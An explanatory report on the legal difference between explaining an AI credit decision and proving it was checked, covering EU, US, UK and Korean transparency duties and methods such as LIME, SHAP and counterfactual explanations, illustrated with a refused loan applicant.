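# What the law accepts as proof that an AI system was checked

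## What an explanation shows and what a check shows

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. Most of these systems use a machine-learning model, a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, without anyone writing the rules by hand. For example, a developer supplies records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and a learning program adjusts the function until its outputs match those records well. The finished model then turns a new applicant's details into a score.

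When an organisation uses AI to help make a decision about someone, the affected person may want an explanation, which is an account of how the system reached its result. Regulators and courts sometimes want an explanation too, but they often want evidence of a check, which is an examination, with a recorded result, of whether the system is accurate, fair or safe enough for its use. An organisation can supply either one without the other. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) sorts the questions by who asks them. People who build a system ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. An affected person asks "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently next time. The question about fair treatment does not fit this division neatly, because the affected person asks it but an explanation of one decision seldom answers it.

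The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, splits duties between two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and a bank that builds one for its own use takes on both roles. The split matters for anyone who has to account for a decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that each firm may know little about the parts it did not handle when several share the work, sometimes because a partner is protecting a trade secret.

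Opacity is the difficulty of understanding how a model gets from its inputs to its output. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate several problems that people group under this and similar terms. A company may keep its model secret, which disclosure would fix. A model may also be inscrutable, with so many interdependent rules that nobody could work through it in their head, even with full access to it. The difficulty depends on how many inputs there are and whether the output changes at a constant rate as an input changes, always moves in the same direction, or ever jumps. Finally, a model can be readable and still defy intuition because no one can say why its rules should hold.

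### One refused loan

For example, a lender might use a model to score applicants for personal loans and refuse anyone who scores below 600. The average score is 640. One applicant has an income of 24,000, card balances at 85% of the limit and four months at the present address. The model gives this applicant a score of 550, so the lender refuses the loan.

Suppose the lender writes back that the income, the card balances and the short stay at the address together pulled the score 90 points below the average, and suppose that this correctly describes what the model did. The letter still doesn't show whether the model is any good. The same letter could come from a lender at which 30 in every 100 borrowers with a score of 550 fail to repay, or from one at which 4 in 100 do, hardly more than among the people it accepts. The second lender would be turning away good customers and explaining each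 refusal correctly. Only the repayment records of many borrowers could reveal the problem.

Discrimination is even harder to see from a single case. None of the three factors is ethnic origin, sex or age. But recent immigrants will often have spent only a short time at their address, so the factor for time at address might exclude them far more often than other applicants. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) warn in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that AI systems can easily reconstruct a sensitive trait from other data, such as shopping patterns, so leaving the trait out of the inputs does not protect against discrimination. They say an organisation has to record the trait to test whether the model uses other data as a proxy for it, and that some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate.

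A check can also miss an error that an explanation would reveal. Suppose the lender tested its model on tens of thousands of past loans and found it accurate and even-handed, but a clerk then typed "four months" where the applicant had written "four years". No test on past loans would catch the error, but the applicant would quickly notice it in a correct explanation. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues put it, statistical evidence cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision.

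### Five kinds of evidence

An explanation and a test result are only two of the things that an organisation may have to produce. People often treat them, together with the technical file, the log and the audit, as one mass of "transparency". For the lender they come apart like this:

| Evidence | Question it answers | Who usually asks | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why did this applicant score 550? | The applicant, or a court hearing the complaint | Whether the model predicts repayment well or disadvantages a group |
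| Test result | How often is the model wrong, and for whom? | A regulator, or a court in a discrimination case | Whether this refusal was right |
| Technical documentation | What did the developers build, from which data, and with what known limits? | A regulator | Whether the system in use still matches the file |
| Log | What went into the system that day, and what came out? | A court or regulator reconstructing the decision | Whether the rule that produced the score was a good one |
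| Audit | What does someone outside the project find? | A regulator, a court or a business customer | Anything beyond the auditor's access and instructions |

Technical documentation, the file on a system's design, data, tests and limits, records facts that nobody could recover from the model alone. Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with credit scoring. One lender may want to minimise defaults, and might have its model predict the likelihood of default. Another may want to maximise profit, and might have its model predict the expected profit from each applicant. A third may want to reach people whom other lenders overlook, and might also predict default but draw on other sources of data. An applicant refused by all three could receive the same list of factors from each and learn nothing about the lenders' aims, which may be the most contestable thing about their systems.

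A doctor who explained nothing at the time can usually still give reasons for a diagnosis later, when a patient sues. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions, and that deleting it can save space and protect privacy. Someone therefore has to decide what the system will log when it is designed. If the lender keeps nothing, it cannot rebuild the score of 550 a year later, however good its explanation software is.

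An audit may use the same tests as the developers did. What it adds is that the examiner neither built nor runs the system.

### Diligence and the burden of proof

Diligence is the care that a law expects of those who build or use a system. Who has to prove it matters a great deal in a dispute, because the side with the burden of proof must establish the disputed fact and loses on that point if it fails.

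According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the person complaining in many American civil cases must first produce some evidence of a mistake or a wrong. The other side must then offer an innocent explanation or concede the error. In certain fields, such as employment and access to housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender are enough to shift the burden of explanation to the decision-maker, so a test result can create the duty to explain. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for an injury without any proof of fault, and the reasons behind the decision don't affect liability. EU product liability rules let a court presume a defect in some circumstances.

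*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) considers a director who follows a model's recommendation and causes the company a loss. Under company law, the director remains solely responsible and escapes liability only by proving that there was no breach of duty. Legal scholars disagree about what such proof requires. Many accept the use of even an opaque model if the company organises its monitoring properly and the results are correct. Others hold that a director who cannot explain the recommendation has made an unfounded decision and so has already breached the duty of care.

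### Whether explanation is the right demand

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a human to do so, since otherwise decision-makers could use AI to avoid accountability. The explanation need only answer one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. An organisation can often find the answers by varying the inputs and watching the output, without publishing the model. They do not want explanations required everywhere, because explanations cost money and may push designers towards less accurate systems. They think explanations are most useful where nobody can fully specify the goal in advance and where the inputs may be wrong, which fairly describes lending.

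*The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (Grozdanovski, 2024) argues from the right to a fair trial, which includes equal means for both sides and a chance to answer the opponent's evidence. It looks at disputes over AI in several countries and finds that experts were concerned with how a system works, while litigants were concerned with why its output should count as accurate. The two EU liability directives then in draft mainly offered evidence on a different point, whether the defendant had complied with standards such as those in the AI Act. The argument is persuasive for a claimant who has to show what caused an injury, because a certificate of compliance does little to show that. It is weaker for a refused applicant who alleges discrimination, because approval rates for different groups would probably help that claim more than any account of the single refusal.

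Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that giving reasons does several jobs in law. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, identify four:

- Reasons improve decisions, because a person who must write them down thinks harder and notices gaps.
- They respect the autonomy of the person concerned.
- They serve due process, by giving that person something to contest.
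- They strengthen the authority of the institution, by making it more accountable, more legitimate and easier to follow.

A loan officer who has to justify a refusal may change their mind while writing, but software that explains a model's score afterwards leaves the score as it was. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine-made explanations do poorly on the first three jobs and very well on the fourth. They worry that people may come to trust a system without good reason. They accept that explanations might still influence the people around the model, such as developers and internal auditors, but want evidence that this happens. But humans are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, whereas engineers can design a system to store its inputs and steps exactly.

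Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, go further and call explainable AI "fool's gold" for lawmakers. They prefer interpretable models, which people can read directly without separate explanation software, though they accept that these models may be less accurate. An interpretable model would show exactly how the lender arrived at 550, but whether 550 predicts default would still have to be tested.

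Selbst and Barocas take the middle position that explanations are necessary but not sufficient. They grant that an explanation can sometimes serve as a check. Researchers once found that a model for predicting complications of pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma did better because they came to hospital earlier and received faster, more intensive care, and the model had picked up the effect of that treatment. But the explanation revealed the problem because doctors already had intuitions about asthma and pneumonia. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even a specialist might not have known how to interpret it.

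People also accept explanations too easily when they fit their intuitions. In another well-known case, a model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round. Similarly, the lender's address factor can be explained by saying that people who have just moved are unsettled and therefore risky, but that explanation isn't evidence about repayment. Where intuition is inadequate, Selbst and Barocas propose that organisations document the development process, recording the choices the developers made, the alternatives they rejected and the care they took.

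Some computer scientists and lawyers would rather have proof that the decision-maker followed its own rules. Kroll and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountable Algorithms* that existing oversight tools were meant for human decision-makers and often fail with computers. Their 2016 blog post, also called *accountable algorithms*, urges policymakers to think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold whatever the input. One aim is procedural regularity, which the article's summary (reprinted by The Living Library) describes as an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case. Their techniques could demonstrate this while keeping the decision process confidential. The lender might use them to prove that the same model scored every applicant and that the cut-off was 600 for all of them. That would rule out favouritism and later tampering, but a model that was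 wrong about everyone in the same way would still pass.

Górski wants a lender to justify its decision as a judge does, with the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, rather than describe the process that produced it. He considers lists of weights and formulas a "regulatory fiction" that meets the letter of the law and leaves the consumer with nothing to act on. The EU's Court of Justice moved partway toward this view in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which held that a bare formula is not enough. Requiring justification does add something in the case of the refused loan. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive tells lenders to assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Income and card debts plainly fit that description, but four months at an address is more doubtful, and a lender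 that only lists its factors never has to argue that it fits.

A justification can be convincing but false. Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the case data and the output of explanation software, but concedes that such models sometimes invent facts. If the lender blamed the refusal on the card balances when the address had been the deciding factor, it would be justifying a decision that its model did not make. The applicant might then pay down the cards, apply again and be refused again.

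## Finding which transparency duties apply, and from when

Whether the refused applicant can demand an explanation depends on where the applicant lives and how the lender uses the score. The same facts largely determine whether an authority can demand evidence of testing. A lender can find its duties by answering four questions and then checking when each duty starts.

1. Where is the affected person? The lender's own address rarely settles the matter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The AI Act, in the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) compiled, covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market, even from outside the EU.
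2. What is the decision about? Lending, jobs, housing, education and health care are on nearly every list. Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually isn't.
3. How far does the machine decide? The laws differ most on this point.
4. Is the organisation the provider, the deployer or both? The deployer usually answers to the affected person, while the provider owes documents to deployers and authorities.

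### How much of the decision the machine must make

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The company must normally let the person call in a human and contest the result, and it must supply meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's data protection authorities would still apply these rules to a lender whose officer only glances at each score and signs the refusal, because their guidelines call for a human with the authority and competence to change the decision.

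The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get the information from the agency, which would have no duty to provide it, or from the bank, which did not have it.

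The judgment sets no percentage for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the lender in the running example bought its scores and refused everyone below 600, Article 22 would cover the seller. If the lender's officers read each file and often lent to people who scored 550, the seller would have a good argument that Article 22 did not cover it.

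The AI Act's heaviest duties depend on what a system is for. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and screening job applicants. A bank's credit assessment system is still on the list if an officer makes the final decision. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things like their reliability or finances, as credit scoring does. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it, as the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms.

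Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers technology that turns personal data into a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if the output "materially influences" a decision in a listed field such as lending or employment. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law does not count clerical uses as material influence.

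Suppose an officer reads the applicant's payslips, considers the score of 550 alongside them and refuses the loan. Because of the officer's review, Article 22 probably doesn't apply to the lender. The review doesn't change the AI Act's classification. Colorado's law applies if the score affected the result, which may be hard to prove.

The Colorado attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 deal with that difficulty through a rebuttable presumption, a fact that a court or authority treats as proved unless the other side disproves it. Crenshaw (2026) describes the rule in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. An output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed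 with it. The deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently studied substantial information, or that the deployer applied a hard cut-off consistently. The cut-off presumably has to be on something other than the score, such as a minimum age, because the lender's cut-off of 600 makes the score decisive.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful officer and an accurate model will often agree. That is true, but only the lender knows how its officer worked, so it seems fair to make the lender produce the record. Officers would therefore have to note at the time what they read and why they refused.

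### The AI Act's new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, the start is now 2 August 2028.

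The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These contain the rules on classification, testing, technical documentation and logging, as well as the deployer's duty to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Other duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). This duty would cover an automated loan adviser on a bank's website. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output in machine-readable form.

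Systems already in use may stay exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was on the market before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 could run it for years without taking on the high-risk duties. But lenders refit their models from time to time as borrowers' behaviour changes, and it is unclear how much refitting counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

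### Whether the right to an explanation already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human took part in the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers that predates the postponement, gives the start date as 2 August 2026.

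Under the Act's wording, that date still applies, because Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the amending regulation postponed only parts of Chapter III. But the postponement may leave few decisions for the right to cover. Article 86 applies to decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which makes a listed system high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that no scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the annex expressly names credit scoring, and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

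Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, of systems that went into service before 2 December 2027 from the whole Act except the bans on certain practices. Every credit-scoring system now in use meets that condition, so on a literal reading Article 86 does not yet bind any lender. But the preamble to the amendment presents the provision as extra time for providers and mainly discusses design and certification, and a lender can explain a refusal without having its system certified again.

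The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this. Article 86 probably applies formally, but a refused applicant cannot count on it against an existing system. The penalty is also uncertain. Agent Liability EU mentions fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry those fines. The Commission's AI Office can fine any breach, but only for the systems it supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. For other systems, the penalty depends on national law.

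Someone refused a consumer loan has a stronger claim under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, whose national versions apply from 20 November 2026. It entitles consumers to an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer also takes part. Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

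### Colorado's change of course

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a different kind of transparency law before the act took effect. The act was the first comprehensive state law in the US to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It required them to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful disadvantage to a protected group through the use of a system. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each system every year. Anyone who met the act's requirements would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The act also entitled refused applicants to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal.

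The legislature delayed the start of the Colorado AI Act from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI alleged that the act compelled speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and violated equal protection. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act.

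The new law dropped the duty of care. It also dropped the risk programmes and annual assessments, which Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* counts among the old act's most burdensome requirements. For decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, a deployer must instead provide:

- a notice that it uses the technology, which can be a prominent public notice close to where people apply
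- a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's part in it, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, with a simple way to ask for details such as the system's name and version and the sources of the personal data
- a chance to correct inaccurate personal data, though not a score or prediction
- a human review on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person who can override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the machine's output.

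Deployers must also keep records for at least three years after each decision. Developers must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for monitoring and human review. A bank that builds a model purely for its own use has only the deployer's duties, which is not the case under the AI Act. A creditor does not have to send a separate notice if the notice it sends under federal credit law also contains the information Colorado requires.

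Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company generally has 60 days to fix a fixable violation before the attorney general may sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives refused applicants no new right to sue, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law, and complying with the new law is no defence. If the developer and the deployer were both at fault, the law divides responsibility according to each one's share of the fault. Neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other.

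The new law could well help the applicant whose time at their address was mistyped by a clerk. The applicant could ask for the data, spot the mistake and have someone reconsider the loan. But the law is unlikely to reveal that the address factor shuts out recent immigrants, or that people who score 550 repay as reliably as those the lender accepts, because it does not require anyone to run the tests that would show this. Deployers must keep the records they need to show that they comply with the law, but without a testing requirement, those records need not include test results. Developers must disclose known limitations, but they will know of few if they have done little testing.

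The annual assessments in the 2024 act would have been more likely to find such a pattern, because deployers would have had to look for one. They would probably not have caught the typing error, and the applicant would not have seen them, since they were for the company's files and the attorney general. The AI Act's high-risk duties also require testing before anyone complains. Until those duties apply, neither the AI Act nor Colorado's law will require a lender to look for a biased address factor, although discrimination law and banking supervision give it reasons to.

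The attorney general's rules could still affect how the Colorado law starts. They were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October 2026, and the law requires their adoption by 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained at the hearing about the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but as Crenshaw points out, that statement does not bind future enforcement.

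The other is xAI's lawsuit, which is dormant. In April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case and gave xAI until 28 days after the adoption of final rules, under the 2024 act or any law that replaces it, to request a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the state will not investigate or penalise alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order predates the new law, so it is unclear how far this protection carries over. xAI may also fight less hard against a law without the duty of care. If the final rules are adopted in late December, xAI's deadline will fall in January, after the law has begun to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower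 Statute* (2026) says the case might delay the law, but a deployer would be unwise to plan on it.

### Other laws to check

In November 2025, alongside the changes to the AI Act, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. The GDPR changes would restate Article 22 as a list of conditions under which a company may make fully automated decisions, and make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Regulation 2026/1744 did not adopt these changes, so the present Article 22 still applies, as interpreted in the SCHUFA judgment.

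US federal rules on credit notices apply whether or not a machine was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a creditor that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice if the creditor relied on a credit report. Colorado's legislature built on both laws in 2026.

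California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but have a much narrower trigger, because the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules do not apply if a person understands the output, analyses it with the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Covered companies must give notice before using the technology and provide information about the decision on request. With some exceptions, they must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. California's privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, including much ordinary loan data.

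The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Companies can now make fully automated decisions more freely, except when they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. They must still inform the person and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision is fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

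South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and classifies loan screening as "high-impact" AI. Operators that use such a system must tell users so in advance. They must also have a plan for explaining its results and main criteria as far as is technically feasible. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### The duties side by side

| Law | Trigger | What the organisation owes | To whom | From what date |
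|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and information rights | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score on which another company draws strongly | Information about the logic; usually human intervention and a chance to contest | Affected person | 25 May 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Explanation and human review on request | Consumer seeking credit | 20 November 2026 |
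| AI Act, chatbot notice | A system that interacts directly with people | Notice that it is AI, unless obvious | The people using it | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on an Annex III system, with a significant adverse effect | Explanation | Affected person | 2 August 2026 on paper; doubtful for existing systems |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | A use on the Annex III list, or certain AI in regulated products | Testing, technical documentation and logs; for Annex III systems, also notice that the system is in use | Authorities and deployers; affected persons for the notice | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for products |
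| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | An output that materially influences a decision in a listed field | Notice, explanation, correction, human review and records | Affected person; attorney general for the records | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal credit notices | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action, automated or not | Specific principal reasons, or how to obtain them | Applicant | Already in force |
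| California's automated-decision rules | Technology that substantially replaces human decision-making in a listed field | Notice before use, information on request, and an opt-out or human appeal | Consumer | 1 January 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Affected person | 5 February 2026 |
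| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, including loan screening | Advance notice, and explanation as far as feasible | Users and affected persons | 22 January 2026 |

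## Choosing an explanation method and testing it

Several of these laws entitle the refused applicant to an explanation, but none prescribes an algorithm for producing one, so the lender has to choose. If its model is too complicated to read, the lender can run separate software after the decision to produce what researchers call a post-hoc explanation. It could instead use a model simple enough to need no such software. The choice affects what the applicant is told, because two correct explanations of the same score can name different main reasons.

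### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016, approximates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. It needs no access to the inside of the model. For the applicant who scored 550, it would work like this:

1. The software invents several thousand people who resemble the applicant, by adding random noise to the income, the card use and the time at the address.
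2. It runs the lender's model on each invented person and records the score.
3. It gives each person a weight, which is smaller the less they resemble the applicant.
4. It fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results. The slopes of that formula are the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as finding the simple model g that minimises

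$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x')-g(x')]^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the lender's model, x is the applicant and x′ is an invented person with weight π. The term Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs in the formula, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the fitted formula subtracts one point for every extra percentage point of card use. It would predict that cutting card use from 85% to 45% raises the score from 550 to 590, which is still a refusal. But the lender's model gives 604 at 45%, because its score rises faster as card use falls. The formula therefore describes the model well near 85% but badly at 45%. How far it can be trusted depends partly on the weights someone has to set.

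### Dividing the score with Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. The inputs are the players, and the gain is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. If the reference group is all applicants, the gap is 550 − 640 = −90.

The calculation needs the score that the model would be expected to give if it knew only some of the inputs. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software borrows the missing values from members of the reference group, runs the model each time and averages the results. Suppose it gets these figures for the refused applicant:

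| Inputs known | Expected score, compared with all applicants | Expected score, compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 680 |
| Income (I) | 620 | 610 |
| Card use (U) | 600 | 630 |
| Time at address (A) | 630 | 670 |
| I and U | 560 | 560 |
| I and A | 615 | 600 |
| U and A | 590 | 620 |
| All three | 550 | 550 |

In the comparison with all applicants, learning the income first lowers the expected score by 20 points, from 640 to 620. Learning it after the card use lowers the score by 40 points, from 600 to 560. The model evidently treats a low income as worse when the card balances are also high. Since the order matters, the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

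| Order in which the inputs become known | Income | Card use | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, U, A | −20 | −60 | −10 |
| I, A, U | −20 | −65 | −5 |
| U, I, A | −40 | −40 | −10 |
| U, A, I | −40 | −40 | −10 |
| A, I, U | −15 | −65 | −10 |
| A, U, I | −40 | −40 | −10 |
| Average | −29.2 | −51.7 | −9.2 |

The general formula for the share of input j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

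N is the set of all n inputs, S is any group of inputs without j, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. For income, this gives

$$\tfrac13(620-640)+\tfrac16(560-600)+\tfrac16(615-630)+\tfrac13(550-590)=-29.2$$

Apart from rounding, the three shares add up to −90, and card use is the main reason for the low score.

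With approved applicants as the reference group, the gap is −130, and the same formula gives −70 for income, −50 for card use and −10 for the address. Income is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The reason changed because the first calculation compares the applicant with everyone who applied, while the second uses only the people who got a loan. The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but a lender could defend either.

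*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with an artificial population of two groups. Comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. A lender should therefore choose the reference group before seeing any results, and record it with each explanation.

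Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Three inputs have 8 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees, but for many other models the software estimates the shares from a sample of the combinations, which adds error.

### Searching for a change that would reverse the result

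A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. The software looks for an alternative applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real one and whom the lender would accept:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 600$$

One answer for the refused applicant is that if their card use were 45%, with income and address unchanged, the model would give a score of 604 and the lender would grant the loan. Anyone with access to the model can verify this by rerunning it with 45%.

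The distance d is difficult to define because somebody has to decide how large a rise in income counts as equal to one percentage point of card use, and which changes are possible at all. Even one method with fixed settings can produce many explanations. Bordt and colleagues tested this with a common type of model on German Credit, a standard research dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A lender could use that freedom to suggest the easiest change or to avoid mentioning a factor it would rather not discuss.

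Bordt and colleagues also tested counterfactual explanations that worked for one model on a second model that had reached the same decision about the person, and fewer than half still worked. This matters to an applicant who spends a year paying down credit cards, because the lender may have refitted its model by then.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes some useful explanations related to the counterfactual. A semi-factual explanation gives a change that would not have altered the decision. For example, if card use of 60% would still have led to a refusal, the applicant learns that a small repayment will not be enough. The LORE method produces a rule for the decision and further rules for reversing it. An applicant learns more from a rule such as "refuse if card use is above 50% and income is below 30,000" than from a single combination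 of values that would have led to approval.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

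Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, using measures based on what the interviewees cared about. Feature agreement is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations share. Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same positions, and sign agreement requires them to push the result in the same direction. The two Shapley calculations for the refused applicant have perfect feature and sign agreement on their top two features, but their rank agreement is zero because income and card use have swapped places. This counts as a disagreement if the lender wants to name one main reason, but not if it wants to name two.

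The amount of disagreement between methods varied widely. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has 20 features and that version of COMPAS has seven. Disagreement was also similar or stronger when the methods explained a neural network instead of a simpler statistical model. But on photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

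Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, but how people handle it is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Fresz and colleagues likewise found no established way to settle conflicts between explanations.

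*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by letting developers control how much explanations disagree when they train the model. This could make explanations more predictable. But once developers have trained a model so that two explanations agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is correct.

### Explanations from someone with an interest in the result

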